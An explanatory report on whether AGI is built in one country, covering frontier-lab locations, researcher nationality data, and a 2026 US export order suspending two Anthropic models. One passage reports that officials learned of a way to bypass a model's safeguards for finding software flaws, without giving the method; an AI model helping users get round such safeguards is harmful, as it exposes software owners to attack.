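# Nationality in Leading AI Labs and the Dispute over AGI Development by One Country

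## What does it mean for AGI to be built in one country?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it, and most of those with the strongest models are headquartered in the United States. Their employees come from many countries, and the systems they want to build could affect every country. Governments, researchers and the companies disagree about whether AGI should be built in one country and, if not, what the alternative could be. Proposals range from wider foreign shareholding in the existing companies to a new international organisation that would build AGI itself.

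"Built in one country" can refer to the people who do the work, the owner of the company, the government that can give the company orders, or the public that gains from the result, and for a single laboratory these can belong to different countries. The phrase also covers both a national AGI project, which one government owns or directs, and private development under one country's laws. The second is the case in the United States in late 2026, where the government has considerable power over AI companies but does not run them.

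### AGI, the frontier and the weights

Definitions of AGI differ in what they require. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill defines it as a system, or a collection of systems, that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks humans can do, and do them more cheaply than the relevant humans "at any level of expertise". He adds that this is a much higher bar than some people have in mind. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published ten months earlier, requires AGI to match the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks, but does not mention cost.

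A system that matched the best engineers and lawyers but cost more to run than they charge would count as AGI under the 2025 definition but not under the 2026 one. The later definition also drops the word "cognitive", so taken literally it includes physical work such as bricklaying, though MacAskill may not have meant it to.

Other definitions set a lower bar. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses the term "minimal AGI" for AI that handles standard human cognitive tasks, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) has no common definition, but most of its contributors had in mind a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy.

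How AGI is defined could matter a great deal in practice. The deadline for permanent arrangements in MacAskill's draft treaty for an international project is five years after AGI is developed, or 2045 if that comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. Two governments with different definitions would disagree about when they had to renegotiate.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. MacAskill treats AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence, which he thinks might follow very soon after. This expectation explains much of why the argument over who builds AGI is so heated, since a short lead in reaching AGI could become a very large one.

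A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The group has no fixed boundary. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses "frontier AI" for general-purpose models at or near the state of the art, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no threshold of size or computing power because the frontier moves as the technology does. Legislators need a measurable definition, so California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a large model that serves as a base for many uses) whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the reason for counting operations: governments can know the planned amount of computing in advance, but they often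 learn what a model can do only after its training or even its release.

Training produces a set of model weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes them as parameters that represent the strength of the connections between the nodes of a neural network, and that training repeatedly adjusts to improve performance. The weights are a very large file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download ("open-weight" models). Others guard them closely, since a thief who copied the file would get the product of the whole training run without paying for it.

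### Where the developers are

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are headquartered in the United States. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is headquartered in London but has an American parent company. The main Chinese developers are Alibaba, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, and Mistral is French.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a rough measure of the concentration. Its authors counted the "notable" models of 2025 in a dataset that the research group Epoch AI curates by hand. The United States had 50, China 30 and South Korea 5. Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. By organisation, the leading companies were these:

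| Headquarters | Notable models in 2025, by company |
|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI 19, Google 12, Anthropic 7, xAI 5, Meta 3 |
| China | Alibaba 11, DeepSeek 4, ByteDance 3, Moonshot 3, Z.ai 3, MiniMax 2 |
| South Korea | LG AI Research 4 |

Epoch AI includes models for historical significance or high citation rates as well as for capability, so a notable model need not be a frontier one. The count also doesn't measure quality, and Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. A model counts towards a country's total if at least one author of the paper introducing it works for an institution based there, regardless of the authors' citizenship or who owns the institution. The tally by organisation lists DeepMind's work under Google, so Britain's score of one is a poor guide to how much British work went into Google's twelve models.

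The cost of training explains much of the concentration. Belfield expected the largest training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, which rules out universities, start-ups and most companies, and he thought governance could focus on five to ten firms worldwide. Yet the American lead depends on foreign production, and in that sense no country builds frontier AI alone. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres by Stanford HAI's count, more than ten times as many as any other country, but a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

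### Four meanings of "international", tried on Google DeepMind

People who call an AI lab international may mean its workforce, its ownership, the governments that can command it, or how its benefits are distributed. Google DeepMind, for example, is international to a different degree on each measure.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London. According to Observer, they started with about $1.85 million from Founders Fund, the American investor Peter Thiel's firm, which took a quarter of the equity. Google bought the company for £400 million in 2014 and later merged it with Google Brain, its in-house research unit in California.

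The workforce spans at least two continents. Google's London campus has room for about 7,000 people, according to ITPro's *Google snaps up former UK HQ amid AI-driven spike in rents*, though that figure covers all Google staff there, not just DeepMind's. Google's *We’re expanding our London home in King's Cross* calls the campus a "key AI development hub" and says people there help build Gemini. Google is promoting its own property purchase, but nobody seems to dispute that serious work happens in London.

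Control over that work has since moved to California, however. Google gathered its AI leadership at its headquarters in Mountain View, according to an August 2026 Bloomberg report published by The Straits Times as *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). After the merger, researchers had kept working on separate continents, which slowed decisions and frustrated people on both sides. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who moved to California, now runs research and operations, while Hassabis remains in London as chairman, responsible for vision and strategy. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, notes that Kavukcuoglu is Turkish-born, spent 13 years at DeepMind, and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The lab can have a Turkish-born head and thousands of employees in London and still take its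 direction from California, so nationality is a limited guide to where control lies. OpenAI and Anthropic also run their model development from California, according to insider.gr's *Google*, a Greek summary of Financial Times reporting.

Ownership is simpler, since DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent company. Foreign investors can buy Alphabet shares and share in the profits, but neither a small shareholding nor a job at the lab gives someone a say over what it does. In October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's growing work with the US and Israeli militaries. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that she also objected to a classified Pentagon deal that had become public in April.

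Washington has much more power to give the labs orders. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use two of its models, even inside the United States, where the law treats such access as a "deemed export". The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that the settlement covered only those models, and that the government could do the same to any lab. If it imposed the same requirement on Gemini, the British engineers in London who help to build it would lose access.

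Britain has some control over the London office too. Its employment law, for example, voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure of wrongdoing. But it has had to negotiate for access to the technology. In autumn 2026 the White House asked companies including OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them for dangers. It reversed the request after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan then confirmed that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The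 same article describes Britain as "not home to any major AI developers", which is fair if it refers to ownership but rather odd given that some of the developers' staff work in London.

The benefits are the hardest part to assign to one country. Some reach Britain by agreement. The UK government's *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth* promises British scientists priority access to DeepMind tools such as AlphaGenome, which looks for weak points in DNA that could lead to disease, along with the company's first automated research laboratory. Other benefits reach paying customers in many countries, and the profits go to Alphabet's shareholders. But benefits that depend on access end if that access is withdrawn. Key (2026), in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, argued after the June order that firms and public services outside the United States could be shut out of a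 technology they had already built into their work. She compared this to the hoarding of vaccines during the pandemic.

Who benefits from AGI therefore depends partly on who has command, and most of the dispute is about command. An American lab could employ only foreign researchers and still have to cut off their access as soon as Washington ordered it. Foreign shareholders would be no more able to refuse the order. Anyone who proposes to make AGI "international" needs to say which of the four things would change.

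### Building together, or agreeing rules for those who build

MacAskill defines an international AGI project as one to develop AGI "that is sponsored by and meaningfully overseen by the governments of multiple countries". Under international rules, by contrast, companies keep building AGI, while states agree on what any developer may do and how to check that it complies.

Belfield's paper sets out both shared rules for AI and a joint project to build it. He proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert material from nuclear power stations to weapons but does not run the stations itself. The AI agency would likewise harmonise national regulation and monitor whether countries complied. A second agreement would help enforce this by barring states without certified regulation from importing advanced chips.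 Separately, Belfield describes a joint venture between the United States, its allies and private companies that would carry out the largest training runs. He sees access to chips as the main reason to join either arrangement.

Most of the diplomacy of late 2026 concerns rules. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly in September that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, and he plans to make this the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency. His plan would not change who owns the laboratories. LBC notes that President Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", so even this more modest plan faces opposition from the government with the most power over the leading companies. Rules could also begin without a universal treaty. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues,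 propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms that would enforce standards for telling military systems from civilian ones.

The two routes would affect Google DeepMind differently. Under shared rules, it would stay an Alphabet company with the same staff, and would answer to inspectors or regulators applying standards agreed by several governments. A shared project might also leave the company in private hands. MacAskill's proposed project would contract the work out to one or more firms, and he names Google DeepMind as a candidate, but the project rather than Alphabet would own the resulting models.

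The two also overlap, because a project meant to be the only place where AGI is built needs a rule against building it elsewhere. The members of MacAskill's project would accept a ban on frontier training outside the project without its permission. Such rules can also exist without a project, though one might follow. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a treaty that restricts all developers, and the conditions under which states could safely relax it. One possible condition is the creation of a single global project, with everyone outside it still under the original restrictions. The paper cautions that this might take an unprecedented degree of coordination between states, and that a successful project could become powerful compared with any one of the states that set it up.

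## How international are the people who build frontier AI?

Nobody seems to have counted the staff of frontier AI labs by nationality. A brief search, mainly for Anthropic's figures, found no lab's own breakdown. Researchers have used conference papers, doctoral records, lists of company founders and visa filings to estimate how many of the people behind American AI came from other countries. These estimates suggest that at least half of the leading AI researchers in the United States came from abroad, with more from China than from any other country.

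### Where leading researchers come from

Much of the evidence goes back to a sample that MacroPolo, a research unit of the Paulson Institute, first drew from the authors at NeurIPS 2019, one of the most selective AI conferences. MacroPolo treated the country where an author took an undergraduate degree as that author's country of origin. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) report in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, that 29% of the 675 authors came from China and 20% from the United States, but 59% worked at American institutions. Of the people at those institutions, 31% had taken their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in India and Europe, so by this measure about seven in ten came from abroad.

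MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the exercise with authors from NeurIPS 2022 and found that China's share of top researchers by origin had risen to 47%. At American institutions, people of American and Chinese origin together made up 75%, up from 58% three years earlier, so the share from all other countries had fallen from 42% to 25%. American AI research still relied heavily on immigrants, but they came from a narrower range of countries.

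These figures are now old, and the sample was fairly small. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes 867 authors of 186 randomly chosen papers, with a margin of error of 7% that is somewhat wider for subgroups such as foreign students in the United States. A rise of 17 points is probably too large to be sampling error. The bigger problem is that conference authors include many professors and students who have never worked at a frontier lab, while labs employ many engineers who rarely publish.

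The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University used a different sample. It took the 100 US-affiliated researchers with the most AI papers between 2010 and 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index (a score that combines the two). The lists overlapped, leaving 217 people, of whom 70% were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Fifty came from China, 14 from India, 10 from Britain and 9 from Taiwan. An American with a master's degree from a British university could count as foreign-educated. About 74% of the 217 held university posts while they published the work, so this sample too mainly reflects academic research.

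### Who stays, and who still comes

Sheehan and Zhuang wanted to know whether Chinese researchers were leaving the United States as relations between the two countries worsened. They looked up the 2025 workplaces of all 100 people in the 2019 sample who were of Chinese origin and worked at American institutions. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries.

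Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and 6 were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. More than half of the company employees were at Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia or Tesla.

The result is close to the historical pattern, in which around 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed long term. This is striking because Chinese students had since faced long visa delays and talk of an outright ban, and prosecutors had indicted several Chinese researchers in cases that often collapsed. But the sample is small, at a hundred people, and leaves out anyone who arrived after 2019.

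The ten who left have also had a large effect for such a small group. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Moonshot's Kimi models are among the strongest with openly published weights, and many American start-ups now build on them. Another founded a company, two took senior roles at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities.

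The evidence on new arrivals is weaker, as Sheehan and Zhuang acknowledge. In 2019, 56% of the authors with a Chinese first degree were at American institutions and 37% at Chinese ones. The 2022 study noted that more were staying in China but did not give the equivalent percentages. There is indirect evidence in Chinese institutions' share of all sampled authors, which rose from 11% to 28%, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. MacroPolo also found that 42% of top researchers were working outside their country of origin, down 13 percentage points from 2019. A fifth of the Indian researchers had stayed in India, whereas previously nearly all had left.

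Although the American share fell, American institutions probably had more authors at NeurIPS in 2022 than in 2019, because the conference accepted 2,671 papers, up from 1,428. China was adding researchers faster, and it had also become a much better place to do the work. Five or ten years ago, Chinese researchers had few places at home to work on the most advanced models, whereas now several Chinese companies train such models. If this is what keeps people in China, easier American visas would bring back only some of them.

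### From a doctorate to a technology company

*Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* (Fry and Glennon, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, bears more directly on companies' hiring decisions. Fry and Glennon followed 1,757 people who completed AI doctorates at twenty top-ranked American universities between 2014 and 2018. They counted anyone with a first degree from outside the United States as an immigrant, and 918 people, or 52%, met that definition. Chinese graduates made up 20% of the whole sample and Indian graduates 8%.

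A survey that asked the former students where they were from showed that this definition had correctly labelled 98% of the natives but only 81% of the immigrants. The definition missed people who had moved to the United States before college or to attend it. If the respondents were typical, the true immigrant share would be about 64%. Only 14% of the students who received the survey completed it, so this estimate is rough, but the 52% figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

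Immigrants were also much more likely to join the big companies. Fry and Glennon drew up a list of top AI employers and recorded the first job each graduate took:

| Origin, by first degree | Graduates | First job at a top AI employer |
|---|---|---|
| Low- and middle-income Asian countries (96% China and India) | 522 | 51% |
| Other foreign countries | 396 | 38% |
| United States | 839 | 26% |

Together these rates imply that immigrants filled about two-thirds of the first jobs at those employers. However, the list is dated. It includes Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Nvidia, but also Disney and Wells Fargo, and it omits OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper's only evidence about a current frontier lab is an anecdote from press coverage that the 11 leading scientists Meta hired for its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were all immigrants. Those recruits were prominent enough to make the news, and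 the rest of the staff may look different.

American visa rules help explain why so many immigrants reach the companies through universities. The main work visa for skilled employees, the H-1B, is capped at 85,000 a year, and a lottery decides who gets one when demand exceeds the cap. About 42% of entries succeeded in the 2022 fiscal year. Student visas have no cap, and science and engineering students can work for up to three years after graduating while an employer tries to sponsor them. A foreign student with a doctorate therefore gets several chances at the lottery, while an applicant with no American degree may get only one.

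Fry and Glennon argue that universities give foreign students a route into industry as well as a visa. Foreign students from the Asian group were more likely than chance would predict to have a supervisor from their own country, who could judge grades from a university that other professors might not know. Supervisors with industry contacts then helped them get internships, where companies could assess them before offering a job. Ji Lin, for example, studied in China, took his doctorate at MIT under the Chinese-born professor Song Han, and went on to Nvidia and then OpenAI, where he contributed to GPT-4. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and most of its evidence is correlational. But if their account is right, cutting student visas or hiring fewer foreign professors would reduce the supply of researchers to the labs some years later.

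### Founders

Immigrants have also started many of the companies. *Most of America's Top AI Companies Were Founded by Immigrants* (2025), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that argues for easier skilled immigration, looked at the Forbes "AI 50", an annual list of promising AI start-ups. Of the 42 American companies on the April 2025 list, 25 (60%) had at least one immigrant founder. Earlier studies found 66% for the 2019 list and 65% for 2023, but on a list this short the difference amounts to two or three companies. The immigrant founders came from 25 countries, led by India with nine and China with eight.

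One immigrant founder is enough for a company to count, which makes the figure sound more impressive than it is. IFP cites one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, Jack Clark, who was born in Britain. OpenAI counts because of Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba, but Musk and Sutskever have left. The list also excludes Google and Meta because they are not start-ups.

IFP classifies people by country of birth. Musk was born in South Africa but took his first degrees at the University of Pennsylvania, so MacroPolo's method would class him as American. Neither method records citizenship. A Chinese graduate who has since become an American citizen still counts as Chinese in origin, although US export law would not treat that person as foreign. The law generally exempts permanent residents too. So the number of people an order against foreign nationals could bar from their work is probably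 well below the number who came from abroad.

### Visa filings

Visa records do have the advantage of naming the employer. Before a company can petition for an H-1B visa, the Department of Labor must certify an application for the job. Business Today, relaying a Business Insider analysis of the department's data, compared certified applications in the second quarter of fiscal 2026 (January to March) with the same quarter a year earlier:

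| Company | Q2 fiscal 2025 | Q2 fiscal 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 | 59 | +490% |
| OpenAI | 20 | 63 | +215% |
| Nvidia | 641 | 765 | +19% |
| Meta | n/a | n/a | −3% |
| Microsoft | n/a | n/a | −20% |
| Amazon | n/a | n/a | −30% |
| Google | n/a | n/a | −64% |

Fortune (2026) found the same pattern in its own analysis. The two model developers increased their filings even though the government was charging $100,000 for some new H-1B workers from overseas.

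The percentages are only a rough guide to how international the people who build frontier AI are. Anthropic employed roughly 940 people when 2024 ended and 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. A company growing that fast would file many more applications even if the foreign share of its staff stayed the same. Google's fall came during layoffs and may have little to do with the team that builds Gemini. In the first three quarters of fiscal 2025, 60% of applications for new employment at Google and four other technology giants were for software developers and only 6% were for computer and information research scientists, according to the National Foundation for American Policy's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026).

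Applications also don't correspond one-to-one with people, because some never lead to an approved visa, as NFAP notes, and others cover several jobs. Figures in the Department of Labor's *LCA (H-1B, H-1B1, and E-3) Temporary Specialty Occupations Program* (2026) average about two and a half positions per application in the quarter.

H-1B filings leave out most of the ways a foreigner can work for a lab, including as a permanent resident, as a recent graduate still on a student visa, or in an overseas office. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* cites a Newsweek count of 219 H-1B approvals at Anthropic between fiscal 2021 and 2026. If all 219 people still worked there, they would be about 4% of the staff, which is far too low to be a plausible estimate of the share who came from abroad.

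The overseas offices do research as well as sales. In September 2025 Anthropic said it would triple its international workforce, with more than 100 new jobs in Dublin, London and Zurich, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to triple international headcount, add offices following latest funding round* (2025) reports that the Zurich office concentrates on research. The H-1B figures would not include these overseas staff or Google DeepMind's researchers in London.

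### Dependence without control

American AI companies would struggle to replace their foreign researchers. In Fry and Glennon's sample, roughly 420 immigrants took first jobs at top AI employers. To replace them with Americans from the same universities, the companies would have had to recruit about two-thirds of the American graduates who chose to work elsewhere, many of them in academia. Higher pay might attract some of those graduates. More Americans might also take doctorates if fewer foreigners applied, but that would take years.

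This dependence gives individual foreign researchers some bargaining power, because they can argue with their managers or leave. It gives their countries no power over the lab, because an employee from India or France works for the company and has no mandate from a government. The employees also have little formal control. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), once its shares are listed, a company belonging to the seven founders will have 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a trust will elect most of the board. Other employees will get a special class of share that votes only on limited matters.

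National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the US order of June 2026 applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Their home governments had no vote on the order. A country can gain a laboratory of its own when its researchers come home, as China did with Yang Zhilin, but it still has no say over the American one.

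## What happened when the United States barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models?

For eighteen days in June 2026, Anthropic needed a US government licence before it could let any foreign person use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its most advanced models. It had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government withdrew the requirement before any court decided whether it was lawful.

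### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It stayed online for a little over three days, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig explain in National Law Review that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 had safeguards meant to limit its use for tasks such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards in Mythos 5 and gave it a more limited release.

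Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had addressed it to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg News saw a copy, and The Straits Times published its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

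Anthropic and most reporters wrote that the order covered "foreign nationals", but Lutnick used the narrower term "foreign person". Under that term, a French researcher with permanent residence (a "green card") would normally have kept access, while a French colleague on a work visa would have lost it. Albergotti (2026) therefore probably overstated the order's reach when he wrote, in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, that the government had told Anthropic to limit access to US nationals. He added that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals, but neither he nor the company gave a number.

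At first, Anthropic disabled the models for Americans as well as foreign nationals. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig point out that blocking foreign logins would not have been enough to keep foreign nationals out. Many companies reach a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. A Canadian engineer's request could pass through an American employer's internal software and look to Anthropic like any other. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

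Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in an analysis on Mondaq. He exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could now supply that model to a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

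This result seemed odd because foreign staff regained access to Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while the more heavily guarded Fable 5 still required a licence. It makes more sense if officials were worried mainly about how many people could reach the models, since Mythos 5 had a limited set of users and Fable 5 was open to the general public. It also suggests that Anthropic's own foreign researchers, who had been shut out for two weeks by then, were not the government's chief concern.

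The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore access.

### How export law came to cover the use of a model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods, software and technology that may also have military uses. If an American company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer at its own offices, this counts as a "deemed export" to the engineer's country of nationality. Defence contractors, chipmakers and research universities have dealt with this rule for decades. It explains how an order about exports could apply to Anthropic's staff inside the United States.

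Licence requirements normally depend on both the technology and the engineer's nationality. Exceptions in the regulations let companies release some controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence. Lutnick's letter contained no such exceptions, so the licence requirement covered Canadians as well as Russians.

A company usually works out whether it needs an export licence from published rules that apply to the whole industry. An is-informed letter is faster because BIS can tell one company directly that it needs a licence for particular exports, without first writing an industry-wide rule. Anthropic could therefore lose the use of its best models within hours while its competitors carried on as before.

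Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the department to place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert an item to military intelligence in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

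Mayer Brown's lawyers doubt that either ground covers the letter's restrictions. One problem is that the letter may have controlled the models themselves. If so, it was the first time the department had treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Even the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered only weights. The 2018 act defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using something else, much as a blueprint is necessary for building a turbine. Lutnick didn't identify anything for which Fable or Mythos was necessary.

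The treatment of remote access is a bigger problem. Anthropic's customers never receive the model weights; they send text to a server and get text back. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software in the cloud is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Companies had relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS authority over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that the bureau did not already have it. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

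The order's geographical reach was also new. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, also describes the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

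A ruling that access to a model is not an export would still leave labs with a deemed-export problem. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article for the website Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel argue that a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology. If an employee tests whether an unreleased model can help someone build a weapon, and it can, the employee may receive controlled information during the test, even if the model as a whole is not controlled. Labs faced this risk before June, and it is greatest for foreign staff who work with the most capable models before safeguards are in place.

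### A lawsuit that ended without an answer

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Legion is a Californian company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and some of its developers work from Canada. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*, a Reuters report, says that Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary order against its enforcement. Its lawyers argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

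Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". That seems a strong claim about a product that had been on the market for three days, especially when Anthropic's older models were still available. Legion argued that AI competition moves so fast that it could never make up ground lost during a suspension. It also sued because its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, thought the order set a dangerous precedent, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. He asked what would stop the government from doing the same to a company like OpenAI.

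Anthropic did not join the case, and said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter. It was already in litigation with the government in two other courts. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the government moved to put the company on a supply-chain blacklist, and Anthropic sued.

*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims days after news broke that the government had rescinded the order. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). That is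 her client's side of the argument, but she is right that the question remains open, and another lab that received such a letter would have no ruling to rely on.

### Why the government acted

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary, and his department declined to comment to Bloomberg. Most of what the public knows comes from Anthropic, which understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Mayer Brown, citing public reports, adds that an American company had raised the matter with senior officials.

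Anthropic thought the response was disproportionate. After reviewing a demonstration, it said the software flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. It argued that no developer can yet build safeguards that never fail, and that recalling a model over one narrow failure would, if applied to every company, "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but it wanted Congress to set out a transparent process based on technical facts.

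Anthropic had an interest in getting its product back on sale, and outsiders cannot check its account because the government has not published its evidence. Anthropic may not have known the government's full case. The company said that it had received only verbal evidence and that it believed the order was based on the report it had reviewed. If officials knew something more serious, Anthropic's rebuttal did not address it.

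Lutnick's order also fit the reported problem badly. It left Americans free to use the models, though a weakness in a model's safeguards is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. Officials may have used export law, which deals with foreigners, because it was the quickest tool available, rather than because they thought nationality was the best way to separate safe users from dangerous ones.

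Albergotti raised another possibility, that the order was political retribution for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The government's treatment of OpenAI is some evidence against this. Citing The Information's reporting, Peers wrote in *Trump’s Burdensome AI Regulation; Apple’s Price Hike* that OpenAI agreed in late June to release its newest model only to a small group of companies at the administration's request, and that the government would approve access "customer by customer". Officials were evidently worried about powerful models from more than one company. But they asked OpenAI and ordered Anthropic, so the dispute may have affected how they treated the two.

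Other observers saw a wider change in American policy. Stefanie Kam, a researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, expected the United States to tighten its controls and use AI exports as leverage against China. She told Bloomberg, in a report that Insurance Journal ran as *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026), that American companies could adapt to a narrow directive but a sweeping one might push innovation offshore.

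The administration has since worked on more general arrangements. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported in August on a new process that could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI, though many details were still confidential. Officials had also circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory body of frontier AI companies, but it was delayed as of late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The administration is also preparing a rule that would again address remote access, this time China's use of advanced chips in data centres in other countries, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*.

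### Barring foreign staff or vetting them

Lutnick's letter alarmed other labs because it resembled a broader restriction that administration officials had already considered. The Information reported that officials had floated barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models altogether. According to Khawam and Schnabel's summary of that report, industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order on AI that President Trump signed on 2 June. Officials had only floated the idea, but ten days after that order, the government imposed roughly the same restriction on Anthropic.

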